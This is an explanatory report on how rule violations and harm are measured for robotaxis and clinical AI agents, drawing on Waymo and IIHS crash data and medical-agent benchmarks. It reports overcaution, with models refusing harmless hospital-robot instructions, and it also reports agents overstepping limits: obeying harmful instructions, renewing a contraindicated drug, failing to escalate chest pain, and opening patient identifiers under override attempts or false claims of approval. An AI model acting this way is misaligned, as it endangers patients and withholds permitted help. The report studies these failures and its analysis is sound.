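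A company could abuse the category of forced violations, because whether a violation was forced depends on when the analysis starts. A car that approaches a blind corner too fast may have no lawful option when a cyclist appears, even though it had plenty of lawful options five seconds earlier. Koopman's criticism of Waymo's Santa Monica comparison also applies here.

### Scores that reward copying a human driver

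Developers often test driving software in simulation by replaying real traffic and letting the software drive one of the cars. Some of these tests score how closely the software follows the human driver's path. This scoring is convenient, but it penalises a car for taking a different path even when that path is lawful and safe. It can also reward a car for copying the human's mistakes.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and they were testing their own planning software. They ran it in 150 scenes from a public Waymo dataset and compared its rule compliance with that of the replayed human drive. The software's compliance was on average 0.04 percentage points lower on 16 safety and traffic rules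 that do not refer to the human's path, and 10.1 points lower on two rules that do.

If all 18 rules count equally, the software's average compliance is about 1.2 points below the human's, and the two path rules account for about 97% of that gap. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the software was somewhat less law-abiding than the human, when most of the gap came from the software taking a different path.

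The average over the 16 rules also hides declines on three of them. Compliance with the speed limit fell by 2.3 points, and compliance with two rules about staying on suitable road surfaces fell by 2.9 and 2.1 points. Gains on other rules offset these losses, so the complaint about copying is justified, but it does not show that this software is free of fault. The software's design may also contribute, because it gives more important rules much larger penalties but does not rank them strictly. A large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can therefore outweigh a small safety violation. To make such trades visible, the software records its deviation from its constraints ten times a second.

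### A monitor on the test track

Jian and colleagues also used their legal checks on real roads. At a national competition in China, they placed a monitor in the boot of each car and tested 20 automated driving systems in 15 urban scenes. The cars were real, but the surrounding traffic was virtual. The monitor received the positions of all the vehicles and compared their movements with the rules that applied.

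More than half of the 20 systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Seventeen (85%) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users only as objects to avoid, without accounting for who has the right of way.

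Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The results are good evidence that a computer can apply traffic law to a moving car in real time. They are weak evidence of how often these systems break the law in ordinary driving, because the team designed the scenes to provoke violations, based on situations in which human drivers often commit them. Virtual traffic also made monitoring easier, because the monitor had the exact position of every vehicle. On an ordinary street it would have to rely on sensors, which can misread a signal or miss a pedestrian.

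### California's notice of noncompliance

Police apply a different test. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. They did not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Har (2025) reported in *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* that the officers' citation books had no box for a driverless car.

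Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 law has also let officers in the state issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company when they see what they believe is a traffic violation. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to the company.

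The company must forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the car's driving seemed to put others at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses the deadline may have its driverless permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

The notice is an allegation. It must confirm that the automated system was engaged and give the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the time and place, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix, as the Miami Herald reported. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, acceleration, braking and steering. It could in principle use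 that data to apply the kind of formula described above to the few seconds the officer saw.

Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, limit the fleet's hours, require a person in the car, or restrict the places, road types and weather in which the fleet operates. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

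Monitoring software can check every second of every trip, but only for rules that someone has written into it. A police officer can notice any violation and judge how dangerous it is, but has to be there when it happens, and so sees very little of a fleet's driving. The number of notices depends on where police patrol and how readily they write them, as well as on how the cars drive. A fleet that operates mostly at night on quiet streets could receive fewer notices than one that works downtown at noon, even if both drive the same way.

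The rules that California DMV proposed before the final version would have companies report notices of noncompliance, among other figures. These notices are separate from parking tickets, for which San Francisco already has counts. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the city received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to July 19. Waymo's service in the city also grew sharply over that period, so the counts alone don't show whether its cars broke parking rules more often. Notices of noncompliance will be just as hard to interpret unless the state also publishes the miles each fleet drove, and preferably the hours and neighbourhoods.

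## When has a clinical agent broken a rule?

A police officer can identify an illegal U-turn from the street and the sign alone, but a reviewer judging a prescription needs to know about the patient, because the same dose of a drug can be right for one person and dangerous for another. Software can use the patient's record to check whether a clinical agent followed some rules, but other rules require a clinician's judgment.

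### Four kinds of rule

Scope limits define what the agent may do. Utah's pilot limits its AI to renewing existing prescriptions. Software can enforce some of these limits. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes Healink, a system for follow-up care after a hospital stay. Before Healink tells a patient anything about medicines, it checks the reply against the patient's prescription record and blocks it if it mentions a drug that isn't listed. The paper calls this a deterministic guarantee, but it depends on the record being accurate. The filter might also block a warning not to take ibuprofen if ibuprofen isn't in the record.

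Hard clinical limits include dose ceilings, allergies and contraindications (conditions that rule out a drug). They are the clinical rules most like a speed limit, because software can check them, for example by comparing a dose with a number. The check still fails if the units are wrong or nobody recorded an allergy.

Duties require the agent to act, for instance by confirming a patient's identity, checking a blood test before ordering a drug, or referring an emergency to a human. In one case from *ATBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for agent safety, an agent changes a patient's COVID-19 status to positive at a user's request, without the required verification. The record system's reply shows a conflicting negative test.

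Limits on data and tools cover which records the agent may open and what it may do with them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turned part of a policy with such limits into code. The code can block access to patient data unless the stated purpose is "patient care", and it can restrict searches that ask for more than 50 results. Five other privacy rules, such as summarising a record instead of copying it in full, were not coded because someone has to judge the agent's text.

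Organisations also add rules that have little to do with safety. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), the sample policy for a patient-messaging assistant forbids giving diagnoses and exposing patient data. It also requires sentences of fewer than 15 words and forbids agreeing with insults about the clinic. An assistant could have a high overall violation rate under this policy just because it writes long sentences, so a useful report gives a separate rate for each kind of rule.

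### Why a departure from a guideline may not be a violation

Exceptions to rules are part of ordinary medical practice. Drivers seldom need them, though a car may cross a lane line to avoid a fallen rider. Guidelines recommend blood thinners for many people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, but a doctor may rightly withhold them from a patient who has just had a brain haemorrhage. A checker that counted every departure from the guideline as a violation would record good care as an error. Even privacy rules need exceptions. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) points out that waiting for access to a record in an emergency can endanger the patient.

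There is also often more than one good way to handle a case. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in simulated visits to a general practitioner, based on real records. They graded the final decision to treat the patient or refer them to a specialist, but did not grade the models against one expert's sequence of questions and tests, because several sequences may be reasonable for the same patient.

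A hospital can still give an agent firm rules by deciding what it must do when a guideline does not fit a patient. It could let the agent depart from the guideline if it records a reason. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so a reviewer would have to check each reason against the patient's record. A stricter policy would require the agent to follow the guideline or pass the case to a clinician. Under that policy, any departure is a violation, even if the same decision by a doctor would be good care. This makes violations much easier to count, but it gives clinicians more cases to handle.

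### An invented prescription renewal

In this invented encounter, a 58-year-old man asks an AI agent to renew three medicines: lisinopril for blood pressure, sumatriptan for migraine and zolpidem for sleep. His record shows a heart attack last year, which rules out sumatriptan. He also mentions that his chest has felt tight since yesterday.

The agent takes seven actions but never tells a clinician about the patient's chest. It asks for his name and date of birth, opens his record, looks up his latest kidney test, renews the lisinopril, renews the sumatriptan, declines to renew the zolpidem because it is a controlled drug, and sends a closing message.

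| Kind | Rule | Times it applied | Times broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renew only listed medicines, and no controlled drugs | 3 | 0 |
| Hard limit | Never renew a listed medicine that the patient's record rules out | 2 | 1 |
| Duty | Confirm name and date of birth before opening the record | 1 | 0 |
| Duty | Check a recent kidney test before renewing lisinopril | 1 | 0 |
| Duty | Pass any report of chest symptoms to a clinician at once | 1 | 1 |

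The rules applied eight times, and the agent broke them twice. Suppose it then handles 99 more encounters without breaking a rule, and in each one it takes five actions and the rules apply four times. In one of these encounters, a woman reports chest pain and the agent passes her to a clinician.

| What is counted | The man's encounter | All 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that broke a rule | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 502 (0.2%) |
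| Opportunities at which the agent broke a rule | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 404 (0.5%) |
| Encounters with a violation | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Reports of chest symptoms not passed on | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

A company could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of this agent's actions followed the rules. That figure leaves out what may be the agent's worst mistake, failing to call a clinician, because an omission is not an action. Counting the encounters in which the agent broke a rule would include that mistake, but an encounter with five broken rules would count the same as an encounter with one.

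Counting opportunities captures both mistakes, but it takes more work because a reviewer has to find every moment when a rule applied, including those the agent missed. Routine checks, such as confirming a name, can also be so common that they hide how the agent performs in rare emergencies. A patient with chest pain would care most about the last row, although two cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

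### The Coalition for Health AI's measures

In 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, published measures for testing agents. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* defines the constraint violation rate as how often an agent "violates formal outcome, safety, legal, ethical, or workflow constraints" during multi-step tasks that prohibit certain behaviours. The definition does not name a denominator, so two hospitals could both use it and report rates that aren't comparable.

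The framework has two related measures that are more specific. The policy-compliant task completion rate is the share of evaluated tasks completed without any policy violation. The output constraint violation rate is the share of audited turns (single replies) that contain something the policy forbids, such as a disallowed clinical statement. The invented renewal fails the first measure but could pass the second, because neither mistake has to appear in what the agent wrote.

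CHAI sets no universal pass mark for violations and advises organisations to set thresholds from their local baseline. It cites one benchmark in which 12 models, tested under pressure to reach a goal, had violation rates ranging from 0% to 62.8%.

The framework also divides handovers to humans into reviews that policy requires, appropriate responses to danger or uncertainty, and rescues from tasks the agent should have managed. Only rescues count as failures. This distinction is sensible because treating every handover as a failure would penalise the agent for getting help for the woman with chest pain. A companion document, CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, arranges the measures in a grid of six types of action and ten areas of risk, and marks where tests are still missing.

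### Refusing harmful requests

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested how 72 language models respond to harmful instructions for a hospital robot. They used 270 instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, pushing a patient out of bed or stealing drugs. Each model received a description of a simulated patient room and 11 robot skills, then either planned the robot's actions or refused, with no physical robot involved.

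The violation rate was the share of responses in which an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, found a breach of at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models did better on average, and the test included none released after April 2026, so these medians probably overstate the rates of the best current models. The gap is still a problem for hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company and so must run a model themselves.

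Models generally refused least often when told to delay an emergency response or tamper with medical devices. They refused more often when told to steal or to destroy equipment, perhaps because the harm is obvious from the words. One device instruction is to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. This could be a proper order from a doctor in an emergency. Whether the robot should obey depends on who is speaking and what the patient needs, and the instruction includes neither.

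A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto therefore rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and measured how often models refused those too. On average, models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and across all 72 models this rate had no significant link to how often they obeyed harmful ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them.

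Adding a reminder to behave responsibly only slightly lowered the average violation rate of the 17 models with the highest rates, from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model refuse 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

The researchers checked only 45 of the judge's decisions by hand, and the judge and the models that wrote the instructions all came from OpenAI. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any exact rate. The rates were also measured only on harmful instructions, which should be rare in a real hospital, so a rate of 23.7% does not mean that a robot would break a rule in about a quarter of its work.

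### Withholding advice during a consultation

Most patients ask for something legitimate, and the agent must follow its rules while helping them. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing refusals cannot show whether an agent checks for urgency during a routine request. It describes two hypothetical agents that both book an appointment correctly. One never asks how serious the symptoms are, while the other asks, notices a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent call. When ten models were tested on 1,200 simulated cases, the pass rate for judging urgency ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest.

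In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested a version of AMIE, a medical chatbot, designed to take a patient's history without giving individual medical advice. They defined this advice as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, including a drug, test or lifestyle change. A second AI agent checked each reply before the patient saw it and could revise it up to three times. After the conversation, the system proposed a diagnosis and plan to a physician, who decided what to tell the patient.

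Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and some of them asked directly for a diagnosis. Each scenario was run by text with the AI, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rule against giving individual advice. The AI withheld such advice in 90.0% of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the physicians in 71.7%. Counting only cases in which the rater was sure that advice had been given, the violation rates were 0% for the AI, 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 15% for the physicians.

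The AI did this while covering more of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, 64% compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. But the comparison is unfair to the physicians in one respect, because they normally give advice and had no special training in withholding it. Breaking this rule is therefore weak evidence of how well they treat patients.

Only one rater judged each consultation, and information and advice are hard to tell apart. In one case the AI told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a request for information or a recommendation. When three raters had earlier labelled 1,309 turns from 100 AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80%. The AI's 90.0% and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' 91.7% differ by one consultation, so the study doesn't support ranking either above the other.

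Here too, the rate depends on whether we count consultations or turns. Those earlier conversations averaged about 13 turns. If the new ones were as long, and each of the AI's six doubtful consultations contained one lapse, the AI would have broken the rule in 10% of consultations but in less than 1% of turns.

### Working in health records

Agents that act in health records can break rules without saying anything wrong. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two open-weight agents in a simulated record system on 315 tasks, such as looking up test results and ordering potassium. Each agent did every task twice, making 1,260 runs. A rule-based checker then looked for errors such as the wrong patient, the wrong dose or a missing blood test. It flagged 25% of all runs, but only 9 of the 587 (1.5%) that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In those nine, the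 agent was right to order nothing but never looked up the result that would justify its decision.

The grader and the checker may have missed some of the same errors. To test what each method can detect, Ghafouri planted one known error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. In 38 copies, the agent skipped a required laboratory check but placed the same order. The grader accepted all 38 because it examines only the order.

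| Planted error | Number | Benchmark grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported test value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

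The grader's good results depend on reference answers, which a hospital would not have for real patients. Without those answers, the checker and the judges together caught 97% of all planted errors. The judges needed to see the agent's actions and the data it received. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. These were short, simulated tasks with one planted error each, so longer cases with several mistakes may be harder to check.

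Judging whether an agent meets its duty to refer patients requires separate rates for missed and needless referrals. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 201 cases that required a specialist and 284 that a general practitioner could manage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 60.2%, but missed 77.1% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% but referred 71.8% of the patients who did not need a specialist. About five-sixths of Sonnet's correct choices were for patients who did not need a specialist, so its overall score is a poor guide to how well it recognises those who do. Newer models may do better, and the answers counted as correct reflect the referral habits of one primary-care network, which another network might reasonably dispute.

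Clinical agents can also break limits on access to patient data. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five models on clinical questions that they could answer without knowing who the patient was. The models could use a tool that returned names and other identifiers from invented records. Under the strictest of four written policies, three of the models still opened the identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In about half to nine-tenths of those cases, the final answer contained no identifier, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the access.

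Under that policy, all of this hidden access occurred when the user tried to override the policy or falsely claimed to have approval. The US privacy rule that limits access to the minimum necessary exempts treatment, so Lee and colleagues present their standard as one a hospital could choose to impose, not as a legal test. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but under the second-strictest policy it failed to open them in 15.4% of the trials where the task required them.

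## How is harm on the road counted?

On the road, researchers measure harm mainly by the crash rate: the number of a fleet's vehicles that have a given kind of crash, divided by the miles the fleet drives. To compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers, they calculate:

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crash rate ÷ human crash rate)

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, according to Waymo's safety data page. They had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1,023 such crashes over that distance, or 3.77 per million miles, which makes the rate for its cars 82% lower.

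### Which crashes count

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact, so the federal files include a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Police records of crashes by human drivers usually include only those with an injury or at least about $1,000 of damage, and many drivers don't report even those. Comparing all robotaxi reports with police records would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

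Researchers therefore choose outcomes that both sources record. Waymo mainly uses three: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag goes off, and crashes in which police grade an injury as incapacitating or fatal. Injuries count whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The collision in Miami Beach, where another car knocked a cyclist into a Waymo, counts the same as one in which a Waymo runs someone over. But Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't include untouched vehicles. If a Waymo braked for no reason and two cars behind it hit each other, its crash rate would not include that collision.

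Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3, because usually only one of the vehicles in a crash belongs to the fleet. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that drives exactly as safely as humans look about 78% worse.

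### Matching the human drivers

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crash rates are higher in dense areas, Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 5 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is suburban.

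For injury crashes, Waymo also adds an estimate of those that never reach police records. NHTSA puts that share at 32%, so 68 recorded crashes stand for 100 real ones, which raises the benchmark by about 47%. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at about 74%. The correction has a bigger effect on the number of injuries avoided. In September 2026, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between 1,023 and 182 crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction, it would be about 514. Some correction is clearly justified, but the right size is uncertain, so "at least" is too strong.

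Waymo makes no such correction for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which may understate its advantage in those crashes. It also can't match human and Waymo driving by time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### Waymo's results

The most detailed peer-reviewed analysis is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, of 87% to 99%), and those with airbag deployments were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly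 less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent. For all types together, Waymo reports 79% fewer injury crashes (Claims Journal, 2026).

Waymo has since published larger totals of 170.7 million miles to December 2025, over 220 million to March 2026, and 271.3 million to June 2026. The table shows the latest rates per million miles and the reductions Waymo reported at each stage.

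| Crash outcome | Waymo rate, June 2026 | Human rate | Reduction to December 2025 | To March 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Each total includes all the earlier miles. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so if the newest software were worse than earlier versions, the total would show only part of the decline.

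The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and otherwise marks the case "unknown". Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

A percentage reduction also depends heavily on the crash rate of local human drivers. Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67). Its reduction relative to human drivers is still smaller in Phoenix, 71% compared with 90%, because the human benchmark is 1.95 there and 6.71 in San Francisco.

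### The Insurance Institute's analysis

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US motor insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable description, left 736.

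The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

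The study's figures also show how much the threshold matters. The table varies only the definition of a Waymo crash and keeps the human rate at 4.06.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 in the final sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

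The top row is misleading because it includes Waymo's scrapes but counts only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Crashes this mild usually cause only dents and scratches. The 41% excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who can be hurt by a very slow car.

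The middle row depends on judgment. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal records mentioned police involvement. The records did for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. If these shares also hold for driverless Waymo cars, counting by police involvement would give about 83 crashes instead of 64. Waymo's rate would then be about 1.66 per million miles, still 59% below the human rate.

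Companies' crash descriptions leave out relevant facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. Of 512 crashes whose records named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, almost always because the company's description did not mention the police.

### Why the percentages differ

The 68% reduction is for crashes worth reporting to the police, the 82% reduction is for crashes with any injury, and the 95% reduction is for crashes with a serious injury. For injury crashes alone, the Institute's figure is 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

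The rates behind those two figures are far apart, however. The Institute reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77. Both had to account for unreported human crashes. The Institute removed minor injuries from Waymo's count, such as a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Waymo kept them and raised the human rate instead. Geography also affects the rates. The Institute's San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The close agreement between the two figures is reassuring given such different methods, though it could be partly luck.

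The reduction is larger for severe crashes partly because nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which have fallen by only 48%. The Institute found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. A robotaxi has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference.

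### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its researchers chose the outcomes and built the benchmark. But the company publishes its mileage, crash list and benchmark data, so others can repeat the calculation, and its method has passed peer review. The Institute's study is the best outside check, but it isn't fully independent. It used Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Mandatory mileage reports, which Teoh and colleagues recommend, would strengthen outside checks.

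Researchers and companies also disagree about which human drivers to use for comparison. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety features with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, which include those drivers and cars. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

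Professional drivers would be another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and its former rival Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, which are too few and too old to show much about the present fleet.

Empty cars make injury rates look better because they have fewer people to hurt. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimated the size of this effect for driverless vehicles from all companies. Among crashes serious enough to involve a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, 28% of those with driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the figure rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags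 go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole benefit, though they probably explain some of the reduction in injuries.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Human drivers in the Institute's data had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove without any, and about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not yet publish a separate fatality rate. In the meantime, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations show what the software could do in crashes that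 human drivers caused, but not which new kinds of fatal crash it might cause itself.

### Koopman's case against a single total

Koopman also argues that even a perfect measurement of net harm would not show that a system is safe enough. He imagines that all US cars become autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that few people would accept it, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

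He calls such patterns risk hot spots, and worries most about those that move risk from passengers onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. He would set several minimum standards and require a system to meet all of them, because any single score, even one that gives pedestrian deaths extra weight, lets a gain for one group offset a loss to another. The system should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, drive defensively, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and follow road rules unless it has a good reason not to. Under these standards, dangerous violations such as passing a stopped school bus count even when nobody is hurt.

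In Waymo's figures, injury crashes were less frequent than the human benchmark by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The Institute can't yet confirm the reduction for cyclists because it counted only three cyclist crashes. It put Waymo's rate at 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with Waymo being much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. The evidence that cyclists are safer therefore comes mainly from Waymo's own analysis.

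Waymo also accepts on its data page that lower crash rates do not establish that a system is "safe enough", and it leaves that decision to its safety case. The two sides therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. It is harder to decide what to do with a fleet that reduces total harm but fails one of Koopman's other standards. Taking the fleet off the road would bring back the crashes it prevents. If the fault occurs on school streets at drop-off time, keeping the cars off those streets at that time until the developer fixes it would sacrifice much less of the safety benefit.

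Rates per mile can also hide the effect of extra driving. Koopman warns that cheap robotaxi rides could increase traffic enough to raise total deaths. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but the true threshold depends on what the rides replace. At its current injury-crash rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. If a ride replaces a trip on a bus that would run anyway, every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

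### What other operators publish

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The Institute judged 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes possibly reportable, but had no mileage for either company and so could not calculate rates. Cruise stopped driverless operations in 2023. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the Institute's crash rate for human drivers, people would have about one and a half police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a full list of Tesla's crashes would show very little yet.

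Because mileage data is missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

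Most of these crashes still involved Waymo cars. Without them, the rear-end figure is about 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45. The method also can't detect when a company's cars have twice as many crashes of every type, because the mix of types would be the same.

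## How is harm to patients graded?

Without severity grades, a count of injury crashes gives a bruise the same weight as a broken spine. Clinical errors need grading even more, because many hurt nobody, some cause a few hours of nausea and some kill. Health organisations wrote their severity scales for events that had already happened, but researchers who test clinical agents mostly apply such scales to advice that no patient has received, so they are grading potential harm.

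### Scales for harm that has happened

In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a five-class scale of patient harm, which Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a similar scale with different definitions, which appear in LOINC, a catalogue of codes for health data.

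| Class | WHO | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms detected and no treatment needed | The event reached the patient, but no harm was evident |
| Mild | Mild symptoms, with minimal or short-term harm and little or no intervention | Minimal symptoms, or injury limited to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay |
| Moderate | More than minimal intervention, a longer stay, or long-term harm | Injury that affects function or quality of life, but not severely |
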